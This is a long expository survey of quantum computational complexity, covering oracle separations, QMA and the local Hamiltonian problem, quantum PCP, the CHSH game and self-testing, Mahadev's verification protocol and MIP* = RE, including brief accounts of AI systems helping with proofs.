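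Aaronson replies in the 2009 paper by treating an oracle separation as a theorem about the number of look-ups. If quantum computers need far fewer look-ups than classical ones, they have cleared "the first possible obstacle" to being more powerful. The classes might still be equal, but any proof of that would have to use some property of real programs that black boxes lack. Aaronson and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that almost all known cases where oracles had misled theorists came from the use of algebra in interactive proofs. None of those cases involves a fast classical algorithm for a problem like Simon's.

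This argument is a good defence of oracle results as limits on methods, but their value as evidence about real computers varies. In *Complexity-Theoretic Foundations of Quantum Supremacy Experiments*, Aaronson and Chen (2016) consider an oracle riskier to rely on the less it resembles anything available in an explicit problem. Period-finding does well by that standard because the remainders of successive powers form an explicit sequence that repeats. Forrelation does worse. When Aaronson proposed it, he left open the challenge of finding a concrete application for it, as factoring is for period-finding.

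Goldin and colleagues asked whether a quantum computer could still prove its abilities to a classical checker if P equalled NP. All known protocols for this rely on assumptions that would then be false. The researchers' construction needed IP = PSPACE, which fails relative to random oracles and Forrelation oracles. They therefore started with an oracle that has enough algebraic structure to keep IP = PSPACE true, and then added forrelated functions. Relative to the finished oracle, P equals NP and such protocols exist.

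### Oracles as a guide to proof methods

An oracle can also show that proving a hoped-for theorem would require new techniques. In the 1990s Lance Fortnow and John Rogers constructed an oracle relative to which P equals BQP but PH does not collapse. So no argument that works with every oracle can prove that P = BQP implies the collapse of PH.

Aaronson and Chen extended this to sampling, where the task is to produce random strings with the right probabilities. If a classical computer could exactly reproduce the output probabilities of every quantum computer, PH would collapse, and this holds relative to every oracle. But real devices have errors, so theorists would like the same conclusion for approximate sampling. Aaronson and Chen built an oracle relative to which a classical computer can approximately match any quantum sampler in polynomial time, yet PH is infinite. The desired theorem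 may still be true without an oracle, but its proof would have to use specific properties of quantum circuits or of the numbers that describe their outputs. The conjectures behind sampling experiments are about such properties.

### Random oracles after the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Fortnow and Rogers also asked whether BPP and BQP differ relative to a random oracle. It is easy to show that if the two classes differ without an oracle, they also differ relative to a random one. The converse would let theorists draw conclusions about real computers from random oracles, but after the random oracle hypothesis failed, they had little reason to expect the converse to hold. In 2026, theorists proved a result close to it.

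HeurP contains the problems that a polynomial-time classical algorithm answers correctly on nearly all inputs. PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP extend BPP and BQP to problems whose inputs are promised to meet some condition. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that, if their conjecture was true, a proof that BQP is outside HeurP relative to a random oracle would also prove that P differs from P with access to a #P oracle. In August 2026, Blanc, Docter and colleagues strengthened the conclusion to PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*. Blanc and colleagues noted that the proof of the conjecture in November made this implication unconditional.

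The difficulty was time. The classical imitation of a quantum algorithm makes few look-ups, but deciding which bit to look up next could take exponentially long. Blanc and colleagues assumed that PromiseBPP equals PromiseBQP and showed that the choice is then easy:

1. Choose bits by the weight the quantum algorithm puts on them when it makes its queries, as in the hybrid argument, instead of by their influence. An influential bit always has substantial weight, so the theorem guarantees that a suitable bit exists.
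2. To find the total weight on a block of addresses, stop the quantum algorithm just before a query and measure which address it is about to look up. The chance that the address is in the block is the weight for that query.
3. Replace the random oracle in this test with a short formula whose values look perfectly random in any 2t places, where t is the number of queries. A polynomial of degree 2t has the same average in both cases, so the estimate doesn't change.
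4. The test is now an ordinary quantum computation with no oracle. By assumption, a classical computer can estimate its result in polynomial time.
5. Split the addresses in half repeatedly, keeping only blocks with enough weight. With 2¹⁰⁰ addresses, this takes about 100 rounds. Look up the bit it finds, and start again.

Finding a bit with high influence seems to require counting, which is why Aaronson and Ambainis had reached a weaker conclusion.

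The result is not a full equivalence between the two worlds, as the following list shows.

| Statement | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| If BPP ≠ BQP, they also differ relative to a random oracle. | Proved |
| If BQP is outside HeurP relative to a random oracle, then PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP. | Proved |
| PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP differ relative to a random oracle exactly when they differ without one. | Follows from a stronger, unproved conjecture |
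| BPP ≠ BQP relative to a random oracle. | Open |

The first two statements are not exact converses, because the second concerns promise problems and algorithms that may fail on a few inputs. To close the gap, the classical simulation would have to be right on all 2ⁿ inputs of length n at once, for almost every oracle, so its chance of failure on each input would have to be exponentially small. In the bounds that follow from the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, the number of look-ups grows as a power of one over that chance, so it would become exponential. Under the stronger conjecture, it would grow only with the logarithm of one over that chance.

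Blanc and colleagues proved an exact equivalence for shallow quantum circuits, whose number of layers is at most a power of log n for inputs of length n. Relative to a random oracle, these circuits can solve some promise problem that no classical algorithm can solve in slightly more than polynomial time (n raised to a power of log n) if and only if the same is true without an oracle. The proof does not depend on the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem. Such circuits are powerful enough to run the quantum part of Shor's algorithm, as Richard Cleve and John Watrous showed in 2000.

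Random oracles offer no easy way to show that quantum computers beat classical ones on typical inputs, because proving this for yes-or-no problems would also prove that P differs from PSPACE.

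## Quantum proofs and the energy of physical systems

BQP describes what a quantum computer can work out by itself. A quantum computer can also check a proof that someone else supplies, and the proof may itself be a quantum state. Theorists found that such proofs are closely tied to the basic physics problem of finding the lowest energy that a system of interacting particles can have.

### Merlin and Arthur

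In the usual story, Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie, while Arthur can only run polynomial-time computations. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is yes by sending a single message as proof.

In the class QMA (Quantum Merlin–Arthur), Arthur has a quantum computer and Merlin's message is a state of polynomially many qubits. If the answer is yes, Arthur must accept some state with probability at least 2/3. If the answer is no, Arthur must accept every state with probability at most 1/3. QCMA has the same rules, except that Merlin must write the proof in ordinary bits. QMA contains QCMA, because Arthur can measure the message first and treat the resulting bits as the proof. Dorit Aharonov and Tomer Naveh defined QCMA in a 2002 survey, *Quantum NP*, and asked whether the two classes differ.

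Arthur can copy a written proof and read it as often as necessary, but he cannot do this with a quantum proof. A gate that copies 0 to 00 and 1 to 11 turns the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, an entangled pair rather than two copies of the original. No other gate can copy an unknown state either. Measuring the proof usually changes it, so a second reading may give a different result.

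To reduce the chance of error, Arthur can ask for many copies of the proof, check each one and take the majority verdict. A dishonest Merlin could entangle the supposed copies with one another, but this does not help him. Whatever the results of the earlier checks, the next supposed copy is some quantum state, and if the answer is no, Arthur accepts any state with probability at most 1/3.

### The lowest energy of a system

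Physicists describe the energy of a system with a matrix called its Hamiltonian. The matrix's eigenvalues are the system's possible energies, and a state with the lowest energy is a ground state. For n qubits the matrix has 2ⁿ rows, but in most physical systems it is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles.

A satisfiability formula can be turned into such a system. The clause "x or y or not z" becomes a term that adds one unit of energy when x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1. The lowest energy is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates. Quantum terms can also conflict in ways that clauses cannot. If one term penalises a qubit in state |1⟩ and another penalises it in state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, no state avoids both penalties, and the lowest total energy is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

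The input to the local Hamiltonian problem is a list of terms and two numbers, a and b, that differ by at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. The promise is that the lowest energy is either at most a or at least b, and the task is to say which. In 1999 the physicist Alexei Kitaev proved that this problem is QMA-complete, meaning that it is in QMA and every problem in QMA reduces to it.

Showing that the problem is in QMA is the easier half of the proof. Merlin sends a ground state, and Arthur picks one term of the Hamiltonian at random and measures its energy. The average result is lower when the answer is yes, and repeating the test on more copies makes the difference clear.

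For the other half, Kitaev had to turn any quantum circuit that Arthur might use for checking into a system whose lowest energy depends on whether some proof passes. In the classical version of this argument, snapshots of the computer's memory at every step are written side by side, and neighbouring snapshots are compared a few bits at a time. This method fails for entangled states. For example, no measurement that leaves out even one qubit can distinguish (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2 from (|00…0⟩ − |11…1⟩)/√2. Kitaev instead put all the snapshots into one superposition, called the history state, and labelled each with the reading of a clock.

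### A circuit with one gate

Suppose Arthur's circuit has a proof qubit, a work qubit that starts at 0, and one gate, which flips the work qubit if the proof qubit is 1. Arthur accepts if the work qubit ends at 1, so the proof that works is 1. A clock qubit reads 0 before the gate and 1 after it. Writing the proof qubit first, then the work qubit, then the clock, the history state is

(|1,0⟩|0⟩ + |1,1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

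Three penalties make this a state of zero energy:

1. The start penalty adds one unit of energy when the clock reads 0 and the work qubit is 1.
2. The step penalty compares the two snapshots. If φ₀ is the part of the state with clock reading 0, φ₁ the part with reading 1, and U the gate, it adds ½‖φ₁ − Uφ₀‖². This is zero exactly when φ₁ is what the gate produces from φ₀.
3. The end penalty adds one unit when the clock reads 1 and the work qubit is 0, which is the case in which Arthur rejects.

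If the gate instead does nothing, the work qubit stays at 0 and Arthur rejects every proof. A correct history then has an energy of ½, because half of its weight is on the rejected final snapshot. An incorrect history can have a lower energy by moving weight to the earlier snapshot, which reduces the end penalty but adds a step penalty. The lowest energy it can reach is about 0.29, the same as for the two conflicting terms above. The lowest energy is therefore 0 if Merlin has a valid proof and about 0.29 if there is none.

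The history of a circuit with T gates has T + 1 snapshots, and only the last one can incur the end penalty. The gap between the two cases shrinks as the circuit grows, but Kitaev proved that it shrinks no faster than about 1/T³, so the reduction still satisfies the promise.

### From five particles to two

Each of Kitaev's terms acts on at most five qubits. A step penalty has to involve the two qubits that a gate acts on and three neighbouring clock qubits, because the clock counts by turning its qubits from 0 to 1 in order. An extra penalty rules out meaningless clock readings such as 0101.

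Forces in nature mostly act between pairs of particles, so later researchers tried to reduce the number of particles in each interaction. Julia Kempe and Oded Regev got it down to three in 2003, and with Kitaev they got it down to two soon afterwards. One of their methods adds helper qubits and uses strong interactions to hold each one almost fixed. Weak two-body interactions with a helper then have nearly the same effect on the other qubits as a three-body interaction. Roberto Oliveira and Barbara Terhal showed that the problem remains QMA-complete for qubits on a square grid where only neighbours interact.

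In 2007 Aharonov, Daniel Gottesman, Sandy Irani and Kempe proved the same for particles on a line, each with 12 possible states. This was unexpected, because the classical version is easy. A computer can go along the line from left to right, recording the lowest energy so far for each state of the latest particle. For a thousand particles with 12 states each, this takes about 144,000 comparisons. This method doesn't work in the quantum case because the particles on the left may be entangled with those on the right.

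### Consequences for physics and chemistry

If nature could cool every system to its ground state in polynomial time, a quantum computer could simulate the cooling, measure the resulting energy, and so solve every problem in QMA. If QMA is larger than BQP, as most theorists believe, some systems would take longer than polynomial time to reach their ground states by any physical process. Such a system would get stuck at a higher energy, much as glass does when it cools without forming a crystal.

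The theorem also limits a standard tool of chemistry. A full quantum description of 50 electrons depends on 150 coordinates, but their density, the average number of electrons at each point, depends on three. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is enough to determine the ground-state energy. The formula for the energy has one part that depends on the molecule and another, the universal density functional, that is the same for every system of electrons. Nobody knows how to calculate the functional exactly, so chemists use approximations. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a fast way to calculate it accurately would solve every problem in QMA, because finding the ground-state energy would then only require minimising a bowl-shaped function, which computers do well. Their proof uses electrons on a grid with a separately adjusted magnetic field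 at each site.

Kitaev's theorem is about the worst case. The systems in the proofs are designed to encode computations in history states, which a chemist would not expect to find in a real molecule. The theorem doesn't show that any particular material is hard to analyse, and the usual approximations work well for many molecules. But hardness does not require exotic forces. Toby Cubitt and Ashley Montanaro proved in 2013 that the problem is QMA-complete even if every term is the Heisenberg interaction, a textbook model of magnetism, with strengths that vary from pair to pair. Gottesman and Irani showed that the problem can be hard for a line of particles even if all the particles and interactions are identical, although the particles need many internal states.

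Other systems are easier, often for physical reasons. If a chain has a fixed gap between its lowest energy and the next one, a classical computer can find its ground state in polynomial time. A quantum computer can find the ground-state energy quickly if a chemist supplies an approximate state that overlaps enough with the true one. *The Commuting Local Hamiltonian Problem* (2026) lists many families of systems whose terms commute and whose lowest energy has a written proof. When terms commute, measuring one does not disturb the others. Assuming QMA is larger than BQP, the theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every system.

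### Why a written proof may not be enough

A ground state of n qubits can have 2ⁿ unrelated amplitudes, far too many to write down. This alone does not show that QMA is larger than QCMA, because Merlin might be able to send classical instructions for preparing the state, or some other classical evidence about the energy. An unconditional proof that the classes differ would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, so theorists looked for an oracle separation.

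In 2006, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg found a problem whose answer can be checked efficiently with a quantum proof but not with a written one. It relies on a quantum oracle, a black box that performs a unitary operation. Their box recognises one randomly chosen quantum state. The prover can send the state itself, whereas a written proof would essentially have to describe all of it. This left open whether a quantum proof is still necessary when the box only answers questions about an ordinary function.

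*Separating QMA from QCMA with a classical oracle* (Bostanci, Haferkamp and colleagues, 2025) explains why that question took almost 20 years to answer. If measuring Merlin's state gave a particular string with reasonable probability and Arthur's test accepted that string, Merlin could have sent the string instead. Arthur therefore has to verify a superposition of a huge number of strings, and nearly all known ways of doing this need a highly structured oracle. The standard methods for proving limits on quantum queries work badly with such oracles. These methods also tend to treat written and quantum proofs alike, so an argument that ruled out the written proof would probably rule out the quantum one too.

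The spectral forrelation problem concerns two sets S and U of n-bit strings. The task is to decide whether some n-qubit state nearly always gives a string in S when measured directly, and a string in U when measured after a Hadamard gate on every qubit. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Reveal the Power of ‘Quantum Proofs’* compares the sets to two shadows and the task to deciding whether one object could have cast both.

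With two qubits, let S consist of 00 and 11. If U also consists of 00 and 11, the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 satisfies both conditions perfectly, because the Hadamard gates leave it unchanged. If U consists of 00 and 01 instead, no state made from the strings in S has a probability above ½ of giving a string in U when measured after the Hadamard gates. For large n, Merlin can prove a yes-answer by sending Arthur a suitable state to test.

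Mark Zhandry, a cryptographer, realised in 2024 that the difference between reusable and single-use proofs could settle the question. The argument begins by assuming that a short written proof exists and then uses it repeatedly:

1. Choose S to be a small set, such that replacing it with any much smaller part of itself changes the answer from yes to no.
2. Run Arthur's check with the written proof, but with an empty set in place of S. By the hybrid argument used for the limit on search, the check must put noticeable weight on strings in S, since otherwise it could not tell S from the empty set.
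3. Stop before a randomly chosen query and measure which string the check is about to look up. If it makes t queries, this gives a member of S with probability at least about 1/t².
4. Run the check again with the same written proof, now with a set containing only the strings found so far. The answer should still be no, so the check must put weight on members of S that are not yet in the set.

This extracts many members of S without querying S. The proof can be replaced by a random guess. Suppose the proof has 1,000 bits, Arthur makes 10 queries, and one string in 2⁵⁰ belongs to S. Guessing the proof succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, and each round then finds a new member with probability about 1/100, ignoring constants. Blind guessing finds each member with probability 1/2⁵⁰. From the 24th member on, the extraction is more likely to succeed than blind guessing, by a growing margin.

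To reach a contradiction, the researchers still had to show that access to U, which is related to S, could not explain this success. Zhandry, John Bostanci and Jonas Haferkamp thought they had shown this, but then found a fatal flaw in their argument. Chinmay Nirkhe joined them in early 2025, and after nine months of work they completed a different version, which describes the strings as identical quantum particles called bosons. The argument does not rule out quantum proofs, because the measurement in step 3 would damage the only copy of such a proof.

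### A simpler proof and stronger separations

Bostanci, Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2026) soon found a simpler route in *Separating Quantum and Classical Advice with Good Codes*. They adapted Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem, described earlier, in which a random function assigns a bit to each symbol of a codeword, and these bits form the codeword's label. Arthur has to find out whether an oracle accepts every correctly labelled codeword or only a few of them. He picks a label at random, uses Merlin's quantum state to produce a codeword with that label, and asks the oracle whether it accepts the pair.

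A written proof would again let someone extract many correctly labelled codewords without any look-ups. This is impossible because any large group of codewords contains many different symbols, and each symbol's bit is set by an independent coin toss. The same method separates quantum advice from classical advice. Advice is trustworthy help that depends only on the input's length.

Neither separation shows that the proof must be quantum if Arthur can ask questions. In the simpler problem, he can send Merlin the random label and receive a codeword in reply. *Separating QMA from QCIP with a Classical Oracle* (Cakan, October 2026) constructs an oracle for which even a long exchange of classical messages cannot replace the quantum proof. This separation cannot hold without an oracle, because Shamir's theorem gives every problem in PSPACE, which contains QMA, an interactive proof with classical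 messages.

Two papers in November addressed another weakness. Wang (2026), in *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials*, notes that the earlier problems could be reduced to ones with written proofs. Wang constructed an oracle for which this fails even with the repeated reductions allowed in the QCMA hierarchy, which is built on QCMA as PH is built on NP. The proof fixes most of the oracle's bits at random. With high probability, a quantum algorithm's acceptance probability is then close to the output of a short classical procedure for every setting of the remaining bits. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem guarantees this only for most inputs.

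Cakan (2026) independently obtained the same separation in *Classical Oracle Separation of QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy and Quantum Cryptography Even When P = QCMA*. Both researchers also found oracles for which P equals QCMA while QMA is larger. In Cakan's version, forms of cryptography that depend on quantum states remain possible, including banknotes that nobody can copy and public-key encryption with a quantum decryption key.

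### Removing the last chance of error

Repetition makes Arthur's error exponentially small, but for about two decades nobody knew whether he could accept a valid quantum proof with certainty, though theorists already knew he could if the proof was classical. In 2008 Aaronson constructed a quantum oracle relative to which certainty is impossible in QMA, so no black-box method can achieve it.

In June 2025 Stacey Jeffery and Freek Witteveen came very close to ensuring that Arthur never rejects a valid proof, while treating his circuit as a black box. Their method, in *QMA = QMA1 with an infinite counter*, reduces the chance of such a rejection to about 1/2^(2ⁿ). For n = 10 that is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁸, compared with 1 in 1,024 for an error of 1/2ⁿ.

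*Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, 2025) then proved that no black-box method does substantially better. The black box in the proof rotates a qubit by an unknown angle θ. Arthur must accept for a wide range of angles and reject when θ is exactly π. His highest possible acceptance probability is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix E(θ), and the proof required a smooth function of θ showing how close this eigenvalue was to 1.

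Aaronson asked GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, and recounts the exchange in *The QMA Singularity* (2025). Its first answer was wrong, but after about half an hour of corrections it gave one that worked, which was to add up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. This sum becomes very large if any eigenvalue is close to 1. Phillip Harris, a reader of the post, then suggested multiplying the values of 1 − λ instead. This simplified the proof, and Harris became a co-author.

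The product is a polynomial in sin θ and cos θ. If Arthur almost never rejects a valid proof, the product must be tiny throughout the accepting range, but it must be at least (2/3)^(2ᵐ) at θ = π, where m is the number of qubits in the proof. Its degree is at most about 2ᵐ times the number of queries, which restricts how steeply it can rise and so gives the doubly exponential limit. A similar argument shows that black-box methods can make the probability of the opposite error, accepting when the answer is no, only exponentially small.

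In September 2026 two groups proved that Arthur can accept valid proofs with certainty. Grewal and Rudolph start from a circuit whose gates contain only simple fractions, so every entry of E is a whole number divided by a known power of two. They then let A = 2E. If the answer is yes, A stretches some state by a factor of at least 4/3. If the answer is no, A shrinks every state to at most 2/3 of its length.

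Merlin picks a string z and sends a superposition of z, Az, A²z and so on, each with its own clock reading. He also sends a number that tells Arthur how to turn the last state back into z, which closes the sequence into a loop. The fractions in the circuit guarantee that this number has a short exact form. Arthur tests whether one step around the loop leaves the superposition unchanged. If the answer to the problem is no, every step shrinks the state, so no superposition can pass with certainty. A generative AI system proposed the core of this argument, and Grewal and Rudolph checked and simplified it.

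*Achieving perfect completeness for one- and two-message quantum proof systems* (Liu and Vidick, 2026) gives the other proof and also covers the case where Arthur sends Merlin a message first. Both proofs of the result for QMA depend on exact arithmetic, which an arbitrary quantum oracle does not permit, so they are consistent with Aaronson's 2008 theorem. The result implies that a quantum version of satisfiability, with constraints on three qubits at a time, is QMA-complete. Theorists had previously known only that it was complete for the version of QMA without errors on valid proofs.

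### The quantum PCP conjecture

Kitaev's theorem is about estimating energy very precisely. In a system with a million terms, each contributing between 0 and 1 unit of energy, the problem may require distinguishing a total energy of 0 from a small fraction of one unit. Experimenters usually care about much larger differences. The quantum PCP conjecture states that the problem remains QMA-hard even when the gap is a fixed fraction of the maximum total, such as 10,000 units out of a million.

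PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proofs. According to the classical PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, Merlin can rewrite any NP proof so that Arthur catches a false one with substantial probability by reading only a fixed number of bits. Approximating the largest number of constraints that can be satisfied at once, to within some fixed margin of error, is therefore NP-hard. The quantum PCP conjecture would extend this to quantum proofs and to the energies of physical systems.

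If the quantum PCP conjecture is true and QMA is larger than NP, some systems must have only complicated states at low energies. A state that a fixed-depth circuit can prepare has a short written description, the circuit itself, and a classical computer can calculate the state's energy because each term in the energy depends on only a few gates. If every system had such a state close to its lowest energy, Merlin could always send the circuit's description as a proof instead of a quantum state.

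Michael Freedman and Matthew Hastings therefore conjectured that there are systems with no low-energy trivial states (NLTS). A state is trivial if a circuit of fixed depth can prepare it. Anurag Anshu, Nikolas Breuckmann and Nirkhe proved the conjecture in 2022 using new quantum error-correcting codes. Their result is only a step towards the quantum PCP conjecture, because the ground states of their systems still have short classical descriptions, in the form of deeper circuits that prepare them.

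In 2013, Fernando Brandão and Aram Harrow made many researchers more sceptical of the quantum PCP conjecture. A particle can be strongly entangled with only a few others, so when each particle interacts with very many, some unentangled state has close to the lowest possible energy, and such a state is easy to write down. Parallel repetition, the simplest classical way to widen the gap, produces this kind of system. It therefore cannot work for QMA-hard systems unless the conjecture is false or QMA equals NP.

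Results from 2026 further narrow the search for hard systems. *Rounding Almost Commuting Hamiltonians* (2026) shows that written proofs are enough when the terms nearly commute. *Frustration Free Stoquastic Local Hamiltonian with Sub-Constant Gap is in NP* (2026) shows the same for systems with a ground state that has no negative amplitudes and minimises every term at once. Neither result disproves the conjecture, since both concern special families.

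In June, Sun and Vidick (2026) made progress in the other direction. *Probabilistically Checking Quantum Proofs, with Interaction* proves a version of the conjecture in which Arthur can question Merlin. Arthur receives an encoded quantum proof and sends it back in blocks for Merlin to measure. Merlin then supplies a classical proof that the results are consistent. The number of qubits Arthur reads grows only as a power of log n, although the messages are much longer. The result depends on the interaction, so it does not prove the original conjecture.

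In October, Bafna, Nguyen and Zhang (2026) found a possible replacement for parallel repetition in *Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness*. Classical methods widen the gap by copying each part of the proof to many places, which is impossible for a quantum state. Bafna and colleagues distribute only the results of checking which terms the state violates, since these are ordinary bits. They first design a network of quantum computers that calculates and shares these results even if some connections are faulty, then turn the network's entire computation into a new system of two-body interactions.

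They proved that in the new system, if the answer is no, every state violates a larger fraction of the terms. The conjecture also requires the violations to be large. A state that violates ten terms by a millionth of a unit each has a total energy of 0.00001 units. The construction also gives each particle many more possible states. In the classical case, theorists bring that number back down by nesting one checkable proof inside another, but nobody yet knows how to do this with quantum proofs.

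## Entangled provers and MIP* = RE

In QMA, Merlin sends a single message and Arthur checks it. A classical computer that can also ask questions can verify much harder claims, and it can verify even harder ones by questioning two provers separately. In 2020 five researchers proved that if the two provers share entanglement, they can convince a classical checker of the answers to some problems that no computer can solve.

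### Checking a sum without adding it up

Shamir's proof that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, builds on a method for checking a sum with exponentially many terms. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found this method shortly before. Suppose a prover claims that the formula "x or y" has three satisfying assignments. The formula can be written as the polynomial g(x, y) = x + y − xy, so the claim is that the values of g at the four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 3.

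1. The prover sends h(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is x + 1. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 3.
2. The checker picks a random number, such as x = 5. Since h(5) = 6, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6, which involves one variable fewer.
3. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 5 − 4y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, and these add up to 6.
4. The checker picks another random number, such as y = 3, and works out g(5, 3) = −7 from the formula. This agrees with 5 − 4 × 3.

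A prover who claimed four assignments would have to send a different h in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost always leaves the prover with another false claim, which the checker discovers at the end. Larger formulas give curves of low degree, and two different curves of this kind also meet in few points. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the check takes 100 rounds.

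In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced interactive proofs with two provers who cannot communicate during the questioning. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund soon proved that the resulting class, MIP, equals NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have exponentially long proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. The MIP checker runs in polynomial time, so it asks about only a few places in such a proof and compares the two provers' answers.

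### The CHSH game

Provers in separate rooms can still share entangled particles. The simplest game in which this helps is CHSH, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who proposed the underlying experiment in 1969. A referee sends a random bit x to Alice and a random bit y to Bob, and each replies with one bit. They win if their replies are equal, except when x and y are both 1, in which case the replies must differ.

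Without entanglement, Alice and Bob can win at most 75% of the time. Suppose each player has a fixed reply to each question. To win whenever at least one bit is 0, Alice's reply to 0 must equal both of Bob's replies, and her reply to 1 must equal Bob's reply to 0. All four replies are then equal, so the players lose when both bits are 1. Random choices don't help, since they only mix fixed strategies.

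With entanglement, Alice and Bob can win about 85.4% of the time. They share two qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and each measures one qubit at a chosen angle, as with a polarising filter. If the angles differ by θ, the results agree with probability cos²θ. Alice uses 0° for x = 0 and 45° for x = 1, while Bob uses 22.5° for y = 0 and −22.5° for y = 1. Their angles differ by 67.5° when both bits are 1 and by 22.5° otherwise, so the chance of winning is always cos²(22.5°). Neither player learns the other's question, because each reply on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

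Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no entangled strategy does better. The proof represents Alice's two measurements by matrices A₀ and A₁, and Bob's by B₀ and B₁. The outcomes are +1 and −1, so each matrix squares to the identity. The chance of winning is 1/2 + C/8, where C is the average value of A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁. Alice's matrices commute with Bob's because they act on different particles, and squaring this expression gives

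4 − (A₀A₁ − A₁A₀)(B₀B₁ − B₁B₀).

Each bracket has size at most 2, so C² is at most 8 and C is at most 2√2, which gives a winning probability of at most 85.4%. In a classical strategy the matrices are ordinary numbers, so both brackets are zero and C is at most 2, which gives at most 75%.

### What a high score certifies

To reach 85.4%, the players must make both brackets as large as possible, which forces A₀A₁ = −A₁A₀. Any two measurements with this property behave like measuring a qubit directly and measuring it after a Hadamard gate. Alice's and Bob's devices must therefore each contain a qubit, and the two qubits must be in the entangled state given above. The referee can conclude this from the scores without opening either device. Dominic Mayers and Andrew Yao called this idea self-testing. If the score falls short of the maximum by δ, the state is still within a constant multiple of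 √δ of the ideal one.

Self-testing assumes that quantum mechanics is correct and that the devices cannot communicate during a round. It does not require trusting the manufacturer, so physicists call such tests device-independent. In 2015 a group at Delft University of Technology played the game with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart and won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. Classical players had at most a 4% chance of doing so well. Over 1,000 rounds, their chance of scoring 85.4% would be less than one in 100 trillion.

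Cryptographers can use the game to create secret keys. If two devices win clearly more than 75% of rounds, nobody can have fixed all their answers in advance, so even a manufacturer trying to eavesdrop could not fully predict them. In 2022 a group at Oxford produced a 95,628-bit key this way, using 1.5 million entangled pairs over about eight hours.

Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani extended self-testing to whole computations in 2013. They showed that a classical user can direct two untrusted quantum computers through any quantum computation and check the result, as long as the machines share entanglement and cannot communicate with each other. Someone who rents a single quantum computer over the internet cannot use this method.

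### Checking a single quantum computer

In 2018 Urmila Mahadev replaced the second machine with cryptography. Mahadev's protocol lets a classical user check one quantum computer, and it builds on Kitaev's history states. The machine prepares a history state of the computation, whose energy shows whether the claimed result is right. For a suitable choice of energy terms, the user can estimate that energy from measurements of single qubits, each made either directly or after a Hadamard gate. But only the machine can make these measurements, so the user has to force it to report them honestly:

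1. For each qubit, the user secretly chooses one of the two measurements and sends a function f(b, x), where b is a bit. For a Hadamard measurement, every output of f comes from two inputs, one with b = 0 and one with b = 1. For a direct measurement, every output comes from a single input. Without the user's secret key, nobody can efficiently tell these two kinds of function apart.
2. The machine computes f in superposition, using its qubit as b, then measures the output and reports it. In the Hadamard case, a qubit in state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ turns into α|0⟩|x₀⟩ + β|1⟩|x₁⟩. The machine cannot find both x₀ and x₁, but the user can.
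3. In some rounds, the user asks the machine to measure everything directly, and checks that the reported b and x really give the reported output.
4. In the other rounds, the user asks for a measurement after Hadamard gates on every qubit, and decodes the result with the key. In the direct case, the output from step 2 already determines b.

The machine doesn't know which measurement the user wants for any qubit, so it cannot tailor false results to the choice.

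Mahadev's theorem is conditional on the assumption that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve "learning with errors", the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. NIST's main new encryption standard depends on a closely related assumption. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for the problem. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug, which Chen could not fix. If the algorithm had worked, Mahadev's theorem would still have been true, but a dishonest machine could have broken the protocol.

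### From cheating to proving more

MIP* is the version of MIP in which the two provers may share entanglement. At first theorists worried that this would only help provers cheat. In 2004 Richard Cleve, Peter Høyer, Benjamin Toner and John Watrous studied one-round proof systems in which, as in CHSH, the checker looks only at whether the two answer bits agree. Classical provers can prove everything in NEXP this way. Entanglement lets provers get away with some lies that the checker's questions would otherwise expose, so the systems then cover only problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which is probably a smaller class.

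Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick showed in 2012 that better-designed questions stop entangled provers from cheating, so MIP* contains NEXP. In 2019 Anand Natarajan and John Wright proved that MIP* also contains every problem whose yes-answers have proofs of doubly exponential length, 2^(2ⁿ). Theorists already knew that this class is larger than NEXP. Entangled provers can therefore prove strictly more than classical ones, and this result doesn't depend on an oracle or an unproved conjecture.

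In January 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Henry Yuen proved that MIP* equals RE, the class of recursively enumerable problems. A problem is in RE if some program eventually answers "yes" on every yes-input, though it may run forever on other inputs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. One can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops, but a program still running after a year might still stop later. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in all cases, and every other problem in RE reduces to it.

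MIP* cannot be larger than RE, because a computer can search for a winning strategy. It tries strategies with one entangled pair, then two, then three, with increasing precision, and answers "yes" when it finds one that wins more than half the time. If no such strategy exists, the search never ends. The hard direction was to show that a polynomial-time checker can verify that a program halts, however long the program runs before halting. The provers may need far more time and entanglement than anyone could supply, so the general protocol has no practical use.

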